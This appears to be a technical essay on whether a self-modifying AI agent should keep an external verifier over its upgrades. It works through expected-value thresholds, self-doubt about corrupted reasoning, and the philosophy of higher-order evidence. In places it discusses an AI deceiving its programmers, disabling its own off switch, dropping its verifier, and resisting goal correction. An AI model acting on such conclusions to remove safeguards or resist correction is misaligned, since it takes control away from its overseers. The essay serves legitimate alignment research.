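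A more lenient verifier can sometimes be worth more than a stricter one. Wang and Qi tested a language model that judged 80 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent, comparing its verdicts with those of a program that checked the airline's database. The judge passed 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones, so a is 0.79 and b is 0.10, and an acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 8. If, purely for illustration, it judged upgrades as well as it judged those runs, and L/g were 100, it would be worth using for p between about 0.93 and 0.998. At p = 0.99 it would be worth 0.68 for a single upgrade, more than twice as much as the strict verifier. Below about 0.95 the strict verifier would be better, and at p = 0.9 the lenient judge would do worse than never upgrading. The measured rates are rough, since all the wrongly passed runs came from a single task.

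Wang and Qi summarize each verifier with a single number, the correlation between its verdicts and the reference. They also tested a second verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. Its correlation was 0.67, close to the language model's 0.70, but it passed 21% of the failed runs and rejected 12% of the successful ones, roughly the reverse of the language model's error rates. With the running example's stakes and p = 0.95, the agent would gain 0.25 per upgrade by checking with the language model and lose about 0.21 by checking with the second verifier, so it needs both error rates to choose between verifiers.

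### Heiner's reliability condition

The economist Ronald Heiner published a version of the lower bound in "The Origin of Predictable Behavior" (1983) to explain why people follow rules when a flexible choice would sometimes serve them better. He started from a gap between an agent's competence and the difficulty of its decisions. In Garrison's summary (*Predictable Behavior*, 1985), an agent should change its behaviour only when its "reliability ratio" exceeds a "tolerance limit".

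Araki (1990), in *意思決定の信頼性* ("Reliability of Decision Making"), writes this as a formula. Let r be the chance that the agent takes an action when it is the right one, w the chance that the agent takes it when it is wrong, and π the chance that it is right. Having the action available is worthwhile only if

r/w > (l/g)(1−π)/π,

where l is the loss from a mistake. If the action is "adopt what the verifier accepts", then r/w is a/b and the condition is the lower bound. It says nothing directly about the upper bound, because Heiner compares having an option with not having it. But overriding a rejection is also an option. The agent would override 70% of the time when the upgrade was good and 99.9% of the time when it was bad, so its reliability ratio is 0.7. At p = 0.99 the tolerance limit is about 1.01, and the agent does better without the option. The ratio passes the limit when p reaches 0.993.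 So Heiner's condition gives both ends of the range, provided that the agent applies it separately to accepted and rejected upgrades.

Araki also explains how a reliable signal loses value when an agent uses it imperfectly. Suppose the agent does the opposite of what the verifier recommends one time in a hundred, at random. It then adopts 30.4% of good upgrades, almost the same as before, and about 1.1% of bad ones, eleven times as many as before. The ratio of these rates falls from 300 to 28, and the lowest p at which the verifier is worth using rises from 0.25 to 0.78. An agent with p = 0.99 would lose little, since the verifier would still be worth 0.29. An agent with a lower p has to follow the veto more strictly.

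Heiner took the argument further in *Rule-governed behavior in evolution and human society* (1990), concluding that imperfect choosers will tend to ignore relevant information even when it is freely available. An agent that refuses to reopen a rejected case behaves this way. It has a persuasive argument for the upgrade but does not act on it, because acting on such arguments leaves it worse off on average.

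Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, raises an obvious objection to Heiner's theory in general. If agents need rules only because their abilities are limited, then more able agents would follow fewer rules and do better. This is correct for the single upgrade considered here. An agent whose p really is 0.999 loses about 0.6 by obeying the verifier, and Heiner's condition gives it no reason to keep obeying.

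### Two fallible judges

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of combining judges who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both judges accept it. In a polyarchy, a project that one judge rejects goes to the other, so it goes ahead if either accepts it. If each judge independently accepts a given project with probability q, the hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and the polyarchy with q(2−q). The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

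The two arrangements differ only over projects with mixed reviews. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the choice between them depends on whether such projects make money on average. For a self-modifying agent, a mixed review means the agent approves an upgrade and the verifier rejects it. At p = 0.99, adopting those upgrades would add 0.693 in gains and 0.999 in losses per proposal, so the agent should require both approvals. At p = 0.999, it would add 0.699 in gains and 0.0999 in losses, so the agent's own approval should be enough.

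In their simplest case, half the projects are good, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and the judges are equally skilled. The polyarchy then does better if a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, as a weak verifier is. Suppose an agent had two copies of the running example's verifier whose errors were truly independent, which is a strong assumption. At p = 0.5, adopting an upgrade that either copy accepts is worth about 0.155, while requiring both to accept is worth 0.045, even though a bad upgrade still loses 100 times what a good one gains. Each copy accepts so few bad upgrades that one acceptance is strong evidence, and requiring a second rejects most of the good ones. Giving the verifier a veto over the agent therefore doesn't imply that every additional verifier should have one.

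These comparisons hold the judges' standards fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let each judge choose a standard to maximize profit, the judges in the polyarchy become stricter, since nobody will recheck what they approve, and those in the hierarchy can be more lenient. A proposer with a verifier behind it can be more lenient too. Without the verifier, only proposals with p above 0.99 are worth adopting, but with it, anything above 0.25 is worth submitting, if a and b stay the same for the riskier proposals. This could benefit the agent considerably, because it can try ideas that it would otherwise have to drop. But the agent then shouldn't assume that p will stay at the level calculated from its record before the verifier was installed.

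Letting the judges adjust their standards can reverse the ranking. With fixed standards, a worse supply of projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example by Sah and Stiglitz with adjustable standards, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half the projects are good. In a follow-up, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they also include the cost of each evaluation and work out how many judges an organization should have.

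### Putting ruin and a 1% gain on one scale

All these results depend on L/g, but the agent may have no natural unit for measuring both a slightly better search algorithm and the loss of everything it cares about. It can still ask itself what odds of success would make it indifferent between trying an upgrade and staying as it is, and those odds equal L/g. In the running example, the agent would be indifferent if a 1% improvement were a hundred times as likely as ruin.

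A rough estimate is often enough. For this verifier, the upper bound on the odds is about 428 times the lower bound, and changing L/g moves the range up or down without changing that ratio. At p = 0.99, using the verifier is the best policy for any L/g between 69 and 29,700, so an agent that could only place L/g between 100 and 10,000 would still know to use it. But the running example's value of 100 is close to the lower end, and an agent that thought a bad upgrade was only half as harmful would do better to adopt every upgrade.

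Being able to undo a change could reduce L that much or more. If the loss from a bad upgrade were only 5, because the agent could soon restore its old code, the verifier would stop being worthwhile above p = 0.88. In experiments on changes to an agent's instructions, Wang and Qi found that restoring a saved copy brought back the old behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. While in force, however, the changes had altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond that variation, and restoring the copy can't reverse a refund already issued. Wang and Qi also excluded misaligned agents. An unsound upgrade might produce an agent that prefers not to restore its old code, which would make the saved copy of little use.

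Bad upgrades also differ in how much harm they do, and a single L can hide this. Suppose a tenth of them cause a loss of 100 and the rest cause none, so that the average loss is 10. If the verifier's rare false acceptances are all upgrades that cause the loss of 100, the average loss per bad proposal with the verifier in place is 0.1, ten times b × L. The agent needs the average loss among the bad upgrades that the verifier accepts, which is much harder to estimate because there are so few of them.

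Some agents might not accept a risk of ruin for any amount of improvement. If L is infinite, any chance of accepting a bad upgrade makes never upgrading the best of the three policies. That conclusion fails if not upgrading also carries some risk of ruin, because the agent would then be comparing one infinite loss with another. Scrivens avoids having to weigh ruin against improvement by setting separate requirements for risk and improvement. But those requirements apply to an endless series of upgrades, and no single decision can violate either one, so they don't help the agent decide whether to accept a particular upgrade.

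## How an agent can estimate its own unreliability

Whether the verifier is worth keeping depends on p, the chance that a proposal is good. In the running example, an agent should drop the verifier once p exceeds 0.993. An agent that has checked the argument for an upgrade several times and found no fault may well estimate p to be higher than this. But the estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, so an agent that might be reasoning badly has to lower it.

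Let s be the agent's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that its reasoning is sound. Let p₁ be the chance that a proposal it finds convincing is good if its reasoning is sound, and p₀ the chance if its reasoning is corrupted. Then

p = s·p₁ + (1−s)·p₀.

Suppose a sound agent is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 proposals that convince it (p₁ = 0.9999), and a corrupted one is right half the time (p₀ = 0.5). The table gives the average result of one proposal, as a percentage of the value at stake, for different amounts of doubt.

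| Doubt (1−s) | p | Adopt everything | Use the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 0.9949 | 0.485 | 0.298 |
| 1.4% | 0.9929 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| 2% | 0.9899 | −0.020 | 0.296 |
| 5% | 0.9749 | −1.53 | 0.290 |
| 50% | 0.7500 | −24.3 | 0.200 |

An agent with no doubt loses 0.69 per proposal by keeping the verifier, but a doubt of about 1.4% is enough to make the verifier worth keeping. More doubt never makes the verifier useless here, because p can't fall below 0.5 and using the verifier beats never upgrading whenever p is above 0.25.

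Nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the agent is corrupted. At a doubt of 1.4%, a convincing proposal has about a 0.71% chance of being bad, and ordinary mistakes by a sound agent account for only 0.01 percentage points of that. If a sound agent never made mistakes, the break-even doubt would rise only from 1.37% to 1.39%. So to justify dropping its verifier, an agent has to become more confident that it isn't corrupted, since better reasoning alone won't be enough.

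The value of p₀ is a guess, but the result depends on it only moderately if corruption is severe. The break-even doubt would be 0.7% if a corrupted agent were always wrong, and 6.9% if it were right 90% of the time. If corruption were so mild that the agent was still right more than 99.3% of the time, no amount of doubt would justify keeping the verifier. All these figures assume that the verifier works equally well whether or not the agent is corrupted.

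### Why feeling sure is weak evidence

An agent can try to estimate s by checking its own reasoning for errors. If it finds none and feels sure, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that its reasoning is sound by the probability that a sound reasoner would feel sure, divided by the probability that a corrupted one would. If a corrupted reasoner would be just as likely to feel sure, this ratio is 1 and the agent has learned nothing.

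Pilots can face this problem. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) discusses hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement at high altitude and can leave the impaired reasoning seeming fine. He quotes a warning from a piloting magazine that a hypoxic pilot may even feel more confident and relaxed than usual. Feeling sure would then be slight evidence of impaired reasoning. If 90% of sound reasoners and 99% of corrupted ones would feel sure about an upgrade, an agent with a doubt of 1.3% should raise it to 1.43% on noticing that it feels sure. In the running example, that increase is enough to make the agent keep the verifier instead of dropping it.

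To reduce its doubt, the agent needs a test that a corrupted reasoner would often fail. Suppose a sound reasoner always passes the test and a corrupted one passes it one time in four. Passing would lower the agent's doubt from 5% to 1.3%, just low enough to drop the verifier. But a corrupted agent that grades its own test will probably mark its answers correct.

### Corrupted hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, drew a rule of conduct from this problem in two blog posts in October 2008. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* starts from people who seize power sincerely believing that they will use it for everyone's good, and then use it for themselves. Yudkowsky argues that people behave this way because their ancestors did, and left descendants by it. In his view, people therefore run on "corrupted hardware", and their feeling that seizing power is righteous may be little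 evidence that it would do any good.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The rule can't make an exception for cases where seizing power really would help, because people who wrongly believed it would help would think the exception applied to them. Yudkowsky still justifies the rule by its consequences, since people who know that a certain kind of judgement tends to go wrong get better results by not acting on it. Similarly, the agent with p = 0.99 does better by obeying a rejection it believes is mistaken.

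Self-doubt doesn't always favour caution. Yudkowsky imagines minds with the opposite bias, which overestimate how much their own gains harm others. They would need a rule to benefit themselves even when it seems harmful, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. The agent in the running example has reason to be cautious because a bad upgrade loses a hundred times what a good one gains.

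Yudkowsky also declines to apply the rule to a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates. He argues that the tendency of power to corrupt is a specific biological adaptation, which wouldn't appear in an AI's code by itself. That seems right, but an artificial agent's reasoning could also be corrupted by software bugs, goals that its designers specified badly, or damage from an earlier upgrade. The agent needs its own evidence about how likely these are and can't use an estimate from human history.

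The second post, *Ethical Injunctions*, does apply the idea to a self-modifying AI whose programmers haven't finished its goals. If this AI decides to deceive its programmers, they would conclude that something has probably gone wrong with its goals. Yudkowsky proposes a rule under which the AI shuts itself down whenever it decides that deceiving them is right. The AI would keep this rule when it rewrites itself, provided it understands that it is unfinished and cares about what the programmers intended. The shutdown has to be automatic because the AI could foresee that a malfunctioning later version, if given the choice, would probably decide against shutting down.

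Reaching a particular conclusion can be strong evidence that an agent is corrupted. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a sound agent would decide to deceive its programmers in one situation out of 10,000, and a corrupted agent in one out of two. An agent that initially sees a 1.4% chance that it is corrupted should raise that to about 98.6% if it decides to deceive them. Being convinced by an ordinary upgrade is much weaker evidence of corruption, because sound agents are often convinced by upgrades. An upgrade whose main attraction is that it removes a safeguard may be closer to the deception case.

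Yudkowsky had not worked out the mathematics of such a rule, and was unsure about endorsing injunctions that bind a person in every possible state of belief. The post also supports such injunctions on the ground that some actions occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the decider's model leaves out, even when the decider is perfectly sane. This is a reason to set p₁ in the calculation above lower than the agent's model of the world suggests.

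### Taking an outside view

People often correct for their own errors by asking how similar judgements turned out, which psychologists call taking the outside view. Someone who feels sure of finishing a project in a week, and whose projects have always taken longer, can allow extra time without finding any flaw in the plan. A program that knows its own code could do this much more thoroughly, by running copies of itself on cases where it already knows the answer. An assistant that is about to disable its own off switch, because it believes its user would want that, could proceed as follows:

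1. Invent many users, each with known preferences and a known tendency to make mistakes.
2. Run a copy of its own learning procedure on each one and let the copy form beliefs about what that user wants.
3. Pick out the runs in which the copy decides that it should disable the switch.
4. Count how often the copy was right.

If the copies were usually wrong, the assistant should leave the switch alone, however good its reasons seem. For upgrades, the agent could show its copies a mixture of proposals, some with planted faults, and count how many of the proposals that convinced them were bad. This would estimate p without first estimating s. The test would have to be fairly long to justify dropping the verifier, because about 430 convincing proposals in a row would have to turn out good to rule out a failure rate above 0.7% with 95% confidence.

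The agent also has to decide which cases count as similar, which is known as the reference-class problem. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 convincing changes to minor settings were good, but only 9 of 10 convincing changes to the agent's core reasoning were. The agent should drop the verifier if it pools all the cases, which gives p = 0.9989, but keep it if it counts only core changes, which gives p = 0.9. The narrower class looks more relevant to the next core change, but ten cases are too few to rely on, and an agent that wants the upgrade can usually find some class that favours it.

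A more serious objection is that the agent invents the users from its own model of what people are like. Suppose it wrongly assumes that people want the world to reach some ideal state and then never change. Every invented user will want this too. The copies will learn those preferences correctly and pass the test, and the agent will then give real people an unchanging world that they don't want. Simulation can reveal that the agent reasons badly from its assumptions, but it can't reveal a false assumption that also determines which answers count as correct. An agent testing itself on upgrades has the same problem if it judges them by its own definition of expected utility. It needs at least some answers from elsewhere, such as a proof checker or people's reports of what they want.

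Deciding exactly what to copy is also difficult. If the copies don't take the outside view themselves, they aren't quite the agent whose reliability is in question. If they do, each has to run its own copies, and the agent has to cut the series off somewhere.

### Whether a correct reasoner should give way

The formula for p raises a philosophical puzzle. If the argument for an upgrade is valid and its premises are true, the upgrade is good whether or not the agent is corrupted, so it seems that p₀ should be 1 and the agent's self-doubt should make no difference. To get p₀ = 0.5, the agent has to set the argument aside and consider only that a reasoner like itself found it convincing. Philosophers disagree about whether doing so is rational. They call the information that prompts it higher-order evidence, because it bears on the quality of someone's thinking rather than directly on the subject.

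Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, defends setting the argument aside, at least partly. In one example, a volunteer solves an easy logic puzzle and then learns that the coffee served beforehand contained a drug that makes 80% of people get almost all such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. The volunteer has seen videos of earlier subjects fervently defending absurd answers. Christensen argues that the volunteer's confidence should drop sharply, even if the volunteer is among the immune 20% and solved the puzzle perfectly. Otherwise the volunteer could reason, "My answer is right, and the drug would have made me get it wrong, so I must be immune," but susceptible subjects could reason the same way.

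Christensen observes that this kind of evidence matters only to the person it concerns. A friend who knows about the volunteer's coffee but was not drugged can still trust the same solution. This helps an agent with a separate verifier, because doubt about the proposer's reasoning is no reason for the verifier to lower its confidence in a proof it has checked itself.

Elga reaches a similar conclusion about a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that the plane is high enough to cause hypoxia. The pilot should become much less confident even if the calculation was flawless. But Elga limits this conclusion to influences that may have led people to violate their own standards of reasoning. Suppose a coin toss sent a scholar to Oxford rather than Harvard, and the two universities teach different standards, which their students apply perfectly. Elga thinks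 that learning this gives the scholar no reason for doubt beyond the general sceptical worry that any coherent set of beliefs might be wrong.

That limit matters for self-modifying agents because an unsound upgrade may either make an agent reason badly by its own standards or change its standards or goals. If Elga is right, an agent whose standards had changed could learn exactly how it acquired the new ones and still have no special reason to distrust them. Higher-order evidence would then protect much better against bad reasoning than against value drift.

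Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, gives a rule for how far confidence should move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* states it like this, where P is the agent's credence and PR is objective probability:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

If an agent believes q to degree x, and the things it believes to degree x are true with probability y, it should believe q to degree y. This rule follows from the laws of probability together with the principle that credences should match known objective chances. For example, an agent that is 99.99% confident in an upgrade, and learns that upgrades it is this confident in are good 99% of the time, should lower its confidence to 99%. The argument for the upgrade still matters because it determines x, and an agent may be reliable at one level of confidence and unreliable at another. Psychologists have measured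 the relationship between confidence and accuracy in people, who tend to be overconfident when their confidence is high. An agent that learns it has been underconfident should raise its confidence by the same rule.

Critics object that general statistics shouldn't lower the confidence of someone who reasoned correctly. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an example from Sliwa and Horowitz. Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton is right about what it supports. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each adopts 60% confidence in their own conclusion, Anton ends up no more confident than Ana, even though he reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz would have both Anton and Ana put 60% confidence in the conclusion the evidence supports. But Ana doesn't know which conclusion that is, so she can't follow the advice.

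In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum goes further, arguing that an agent that judged the evidence correctly should not change its view at all. He starts from the widely shared view that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose an agent's situation requires it to believe that an upgrade is good, but misleading evidence makes it rational to think that the situation forbids this belief. If the agent keeps the belief, it does what it thinks is irrational. If it gives the belief up, it breaks the requirement. Either way it is irrational, so Titelbaum concludes that it can't have been rational to think the belief was forbidden.

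Other philosophers accept the combination that Titelbaum rules out. On their view, the pilot should believe that there is enough fuel and also that the evidence probably doesn't show it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Horowitz replies that a person in this position could build up an excellent but unearned track record. The pilot could make many such calculations, trust each result, count each as a success because it agrees with what the pilot now believes, and infer that hypoxia was never a problem.

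An agent can decide whether to keep its verifier without settling this philosophical question. It is choosing a policy for all the proposals that will convince it, and it can't carry out a policy of following only valid arguments, because a corrupted version of the agent would believe it was doing that. So even if Titelbaum is right about what a correct reasoner should believe, the agent should choose its policy using the success rate of proposals that convince it. If the agent is in fact sound, it gives up the 0.69 per proposal that it would have gained without the verifier.

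In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes a pilot, Amelia, who derives C from A and B by correct logic and then notices a high risk of hypoxia. She can lose confidence in C while staying confident in A and B, which violates the laws of probability, or she can stay confident in C and ignore a serious warning about her own reasoning. Christensen thinks losing confidence in C is clearly more rational, but that some imperfection remains whatever she does.

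### Who estimates the estimator?

*Ethical Injunctions* considers someone who proposes to drop the rule, redo the calculation with the risk of corruption included, and go ahead if the action still looks right. Yudkowsky replies, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" The same problem applies to s, because the agent estimates its unreliability with the reasoning it suspects. Elga's discussion of the pilot avoids this problem by assuming, for simplicity, that hypoxia doesn't affect her reasoning about how to respond to the risk of hypoxia.

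An agent that is merely uncertain about s can take an average. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that s should be 0.1% and a 20% chance that it should be 10%, the average is about 2.1%, and it can keep the verifier. If it is also unsure about the 80%, it can average again. The regress becomes a problem when corruption affects the estimate itself.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 20 are corrupted, and each agent is considering one proposal that it finds convincing. Each should put its chance of being corrupted at 2%, which is enough doubt to justify keeping its verifier. If they all keep their verifiers, they gain about 296 in total. But suppose each agent recalculates its doubt first, and the 980 sound agents get 2% while the corrupted ones get 0.1%. The sound agents keep their verifiers and gain 294, but the 20 corrupted agents drop theirs and lose 990. Recalculating removes the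 verifier from exactly the agents that need it, even though 98% of the calculations are correct.

It would therefore help to make the estimate before the suspected corruption occurs. In an example from Christensen, a scientist can be confident on Sunday that if Monday's experiment gives a certain result, a hypothesis is true, even if someone drugs Monday's coffee. On Monday, after seeing that result and learning that the coffee was drugged, the scientist should no longer trust the inference. A reliable record of Sunday's opinion could restore that confidence, but not if the drug might also have distorted the scientist's memory. An agent that stores its estimate where later versions can't alter it is in a better position than the scientist, but it still has to trust the version that wrote the estimate.

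The agent has to stop doubting at some point, because if it suspected all its reasoning at once, it would have to suspect the reasoning that led to the suspicion. *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two versions of the demand for independent grounds, which Vavova and Christensen distinguish. Under the first, people should revise a belief unless they have independent reason to trust their judgement, which leads to doubt about almost everything. Under the second, they should revise only if they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. The second is workable, but an agent that has never looked for evidence of its own faults would satisfy it too easily.

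Schoenfield, in *Deferring to Doubt*, doubts that there is a satisfactory point at which to stop second-guessing. Schoenfield argues that any well-motivated principle for abandoning beliefs in cases like the pilot's would also recommend scepticism about everything. On this view, reasoning aimed purely at truth or accuracy can't settle whether to give up a belief. Roush, by contrast, claims to have a principled way of knowing when to stop.

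The agent's decision is easier than the general problem because it needs only a very rough estimate. In the running example, any doubt above 1.4%, up to certainty that it is corrupted, leads to the same choice. Recognizing that its doubt exceeds 1.4% also takes far less reasoning than judging a complicated upgrade, so there are fewer steps that corruption could affect. If the agent's honest estimate is close to 1.4%, a small error could change its choice but would lose little, since the two policies are then worth nearly the same. The dangerous error is for a corrupted agent to confidently put its chance of corruption near zero.

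### Belief in one's own consistency

An agent that acts only on proofs can't express its doubt as a probability. The Gödel machine, for instance, can't dismiss the possibility of a lucky contradiction, however unlikely, whereas an agent with credences can give that possibility a tiny weight and proceed.

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, assigns such credences to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has proved or disproved. The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can bet. It adjusts them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm works from Peano arithmetic (PA) and PA is consistent, its probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. It also assigns a probability approaching 1 to the claim that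 PA has no contradiction with a proof shorter than some limit, even if that limit grows extremely fast as the algorithm runs.

Gödel's theorem still applies, since the algorithm never becomes certain of full consistency, but a high probability is enough to calculate expected value. If an agent put the probability that its theory is consistent at 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% would use up only a small part of the 1.4% of doubt it could have before needing the verifier.

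The guarantees are about the long run, so an agent can't use them to judge how good its probabilities are when it has to decide. They also don't fix where the probability of consistency settles, which can differ between two versions of the algorithm that both meet the standard. Finally, they hold only if the program runs as written. The possibility of a programming error in the agent, or of a mistake in what it values, adds to its doubt without making PA any less likely to be consistent.

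## How gains and errors build up over many upgrades

A self-modifying agent will probably make more than one upgrade, and a rule that works for a single proposal may work badly over a thousand. Repeated upgrades do no harm to an agent that never errs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that such an agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, as long as it foresees how each rewrite would change its behaviour and judges the outcome by its present goals.

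In their model, as in the suggester-verifier design, each action also determines what the agent will be like afterwards. The action includes the policy, or complete rule for choosing actions, that the agent will follow from the next step on. The agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so utility that arrives n steps later counts γ^n times as much. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1−γ), or 10.

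The proof assumes that the agent's first policy is the best possible. If a successor would act worse in some situation that could arise, installing it has a lower expected value than staying the same, so the agent doesn't install it. Every successor it installs is therefore as good as the original, and the same argument applies at the next step.

Everitt and colleagues use a chess-playing agent to show why both conditions are necessary. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it judges the future by the goals it will have then, it makes the change, because its later self will be perfectly satisfied. If it predicts the future as though rewriting itself wouldn't change its behaviour, it is indifferent between harmless and ruinous rewrites. An agent that avoids both mistakes predicts that its altered self would have no reason to play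 good chess, so it keeps its goals.

Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever goals it began with, so an agent with badly specified goals will resist attempts to correct them. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor might behave terribly in any other situation. That does no harm if the agent is right about what can happen, but an agent this reliable would have no use for a verifier.

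### Which errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but give the agent small flaws. It may choose slightly worse actions than the best ones available, have slightly wrong goals, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. For each flaw, they work out the most the agent could lose from step t onwards, without discounting utility at step t.

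| Flaw | Size of the flaw | Most the agent can lose | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Expected loss of at most ε, judged at the start | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 |
| Goals | Utility wrong by at most ε at each step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | Probabilities wrong by at most ε at each step | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discounting | The agent uses γ where a larger γ* is correct | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where γ^k = ½ | 87 out of 100, if γ* is 0.99 |

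Only the loss from errors of choice grows with time. An agent with slightly wrong goals or beliefs still chooses perfectly according to them, so it installs successors that share its mistakes but don't make them worse. The loss from these mistakes can still be large from the first step, as with the impatient agent in the last row, which can lose most of what was available.

The growth comes from discounting. The first row limits the loss as the agent values it at the start, when a loss of δ from step t onwards counts for only γ^(t−1)δ, so a later loss can be larger without exceeding ε. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit by moving through a series of policies, each of which installs the next. With the numbers in the table, the first 66 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action forever. The agent expects at the start to lose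 less than 0.01 out of 10, but from step 67 it loses everything. With γ = 0.99, this loss could come after a little over 900 steps.

The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. Suppose the agent expects some observation with probability 0.001 and adopts a policy that fails completely after it. If the observation comes at the first step, the agent loses 9 out of 10, but this adds only 0.009 to the expected loss, so even an agent within 0.01 of perfect could adopt this policy.

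The agent's most pressing self-doubt is therefore about how well it chooses its successors. In this model the agent knows exactly which policy each rewrite installs, so if a real agent misjudges what an upgrade will do, that counts as an error of choice, even if its beliefs about the rest of the world are accurate. Such errors should be common, since an agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail. They can also change the agent's goals, because a poorly chosen successor may have different ones.

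A verifier could prevent the decline, but only if it judged each successor over the successor's own future. Tětek and colleagues show that as long as the agent is within ε of the best possible at a given point, its current policy is at most ε worse there than its original one. A verifier that checked this condition at every step, giving full weight to utility from that step on, would limit the loss to ε. If it instead discounted that utility as the first agent does, it would approve the whole decline.

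It's less clear that the agent would want this verifier. By its own discounted goals, the agent loses at most 0.01 from the decline, so it shouldn't give up more than that to prevent it. The discounting might describe what the agent really cares about, but Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that designers would add it because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. In that case, the agent's calculations would greatly understate what the verifier is worth to the designers.

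These are worst cases, and nothing in the model pushes an agent toward them. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody outside corrects it. They leave open whether an agent aware of its own errors would rewrite itself less. In their model this awareness might not help, because the same errors can affect how the agent thinks about them, which is a reason to put the check in a separate verifier.

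### A thousand upgrades in the running example

To calculate the expected value, which worst-case bounds don't give, suppose the agent considers N proposals in a row, each independently good with probability p. Each good upgrade it adopts multiplies the value at stake by 1 + r, and a bad one reduces it to zero. Without the verifier, the expected value after N proposals is (p(1+r))^N times the starting value. With the verifier, it is (1 + par − (1−p)b)^N times the starting value. The table uses r = 0.01 and N = 1,000, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.001 from the running example.

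| p | Expected value, no verifier | Chance of avoiding ruin, no verifier | Expected value, verifier | Chance of avoiding ruin, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0 | about 0 | 13 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.004% | 19 | 99% |
| 0.993 | 18.6 | 0.09% | 19.4 | 99.3% |
| 0.999 | 7,700 | 37% | 20 | 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 19,000 | 90% | 20 | 99.99% |

The upper threshold from the one-step calculation stays at about 0.993 over repeated proposals, because the policy with the larger expected result at each step also has the larger product over all steps. But repetition makes the choice of policy matter far more. At p = 0.999, using the verifier reduces the expected value by about 0.6% on one proposal and by a factor of nearly 400 over a thousand proposals.

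The 7,700 is an average of two outcomes. Without the verifier, the agent has a 37% chance of adopting a thousand good upgrades and ending with about 21,000 times its starting value, and a 63% chance of ending with nothing. With the verifier, it almost certainly ends with roughly 20 times its starting value. At p = 0.993 the two policies have nearly the same expected value, but without the verifier the agent has less than a one in a thousand chance of avoiding ruin.

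An agent that values an outcome of 21,000 at 21,000 times its present position should take the gamble at p = 0.999. For many goals, though, utility doesn't grow in proportion to the outcome. If utility rises with the square root of the value at stake, a 1% improvement is worth only about 0.5%, and the upper threshold rises from 0.9930 to 0.9965. If utility rises with the tenth root, the upper threshold is about 0.9993, so an agent with p = 0.999 keeps the verifier. The lower threshold also rises, from 0.25 to 0.40 for the square root and 0.77 for the tenth root, so a cautious agent with a poor proposer should stop upgrading altogether.

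### When the agent can wait

In the table, both agents receive the same thousand proposals. If good proposals keep coming, the verifier's main drawback is delay. Suppose the agent has no use for more than ten times its present value. Reaching that level takes 232 upgrades of 1%. At p = 0.999, the agent needs about 232 proposals without the verifier and has a 21% chance of ruin. With the verifier, it needs about 774 proposals on average, and the chance of ruin is less than 0.1%.

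Without the verifier, the agent adopts an average of (1−p)/p bad upgrades for each good one. The verifier divides this ratio by a/b, which is 300 here, for any p below 1. So an agent that has a limited goal and enough time, and loses nothing by waiting, should keep the verifier even when its own reliability is far above the one-step threshold of 0.993.

Waiting is rarely safe, though. A competitor may get ahead, the agent's resources may run out, or the old version may have its own small chance of disaster. At p = 0.999, the verifier lowers the agent's risk of ruin by about 21 percentage points but requires 542 extra proposals. If the agent also faced a 0.05% outside risk of ruin during each proposal, the extra proposals would add about as much risk as the verifier removed.

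### One lasting fault or many separate mistakes

The formulas above assume that each proposal has an independent chance of being bad. But an agent's reasoning may be either sound or corrupted for the whole series, and the agent may not know which.

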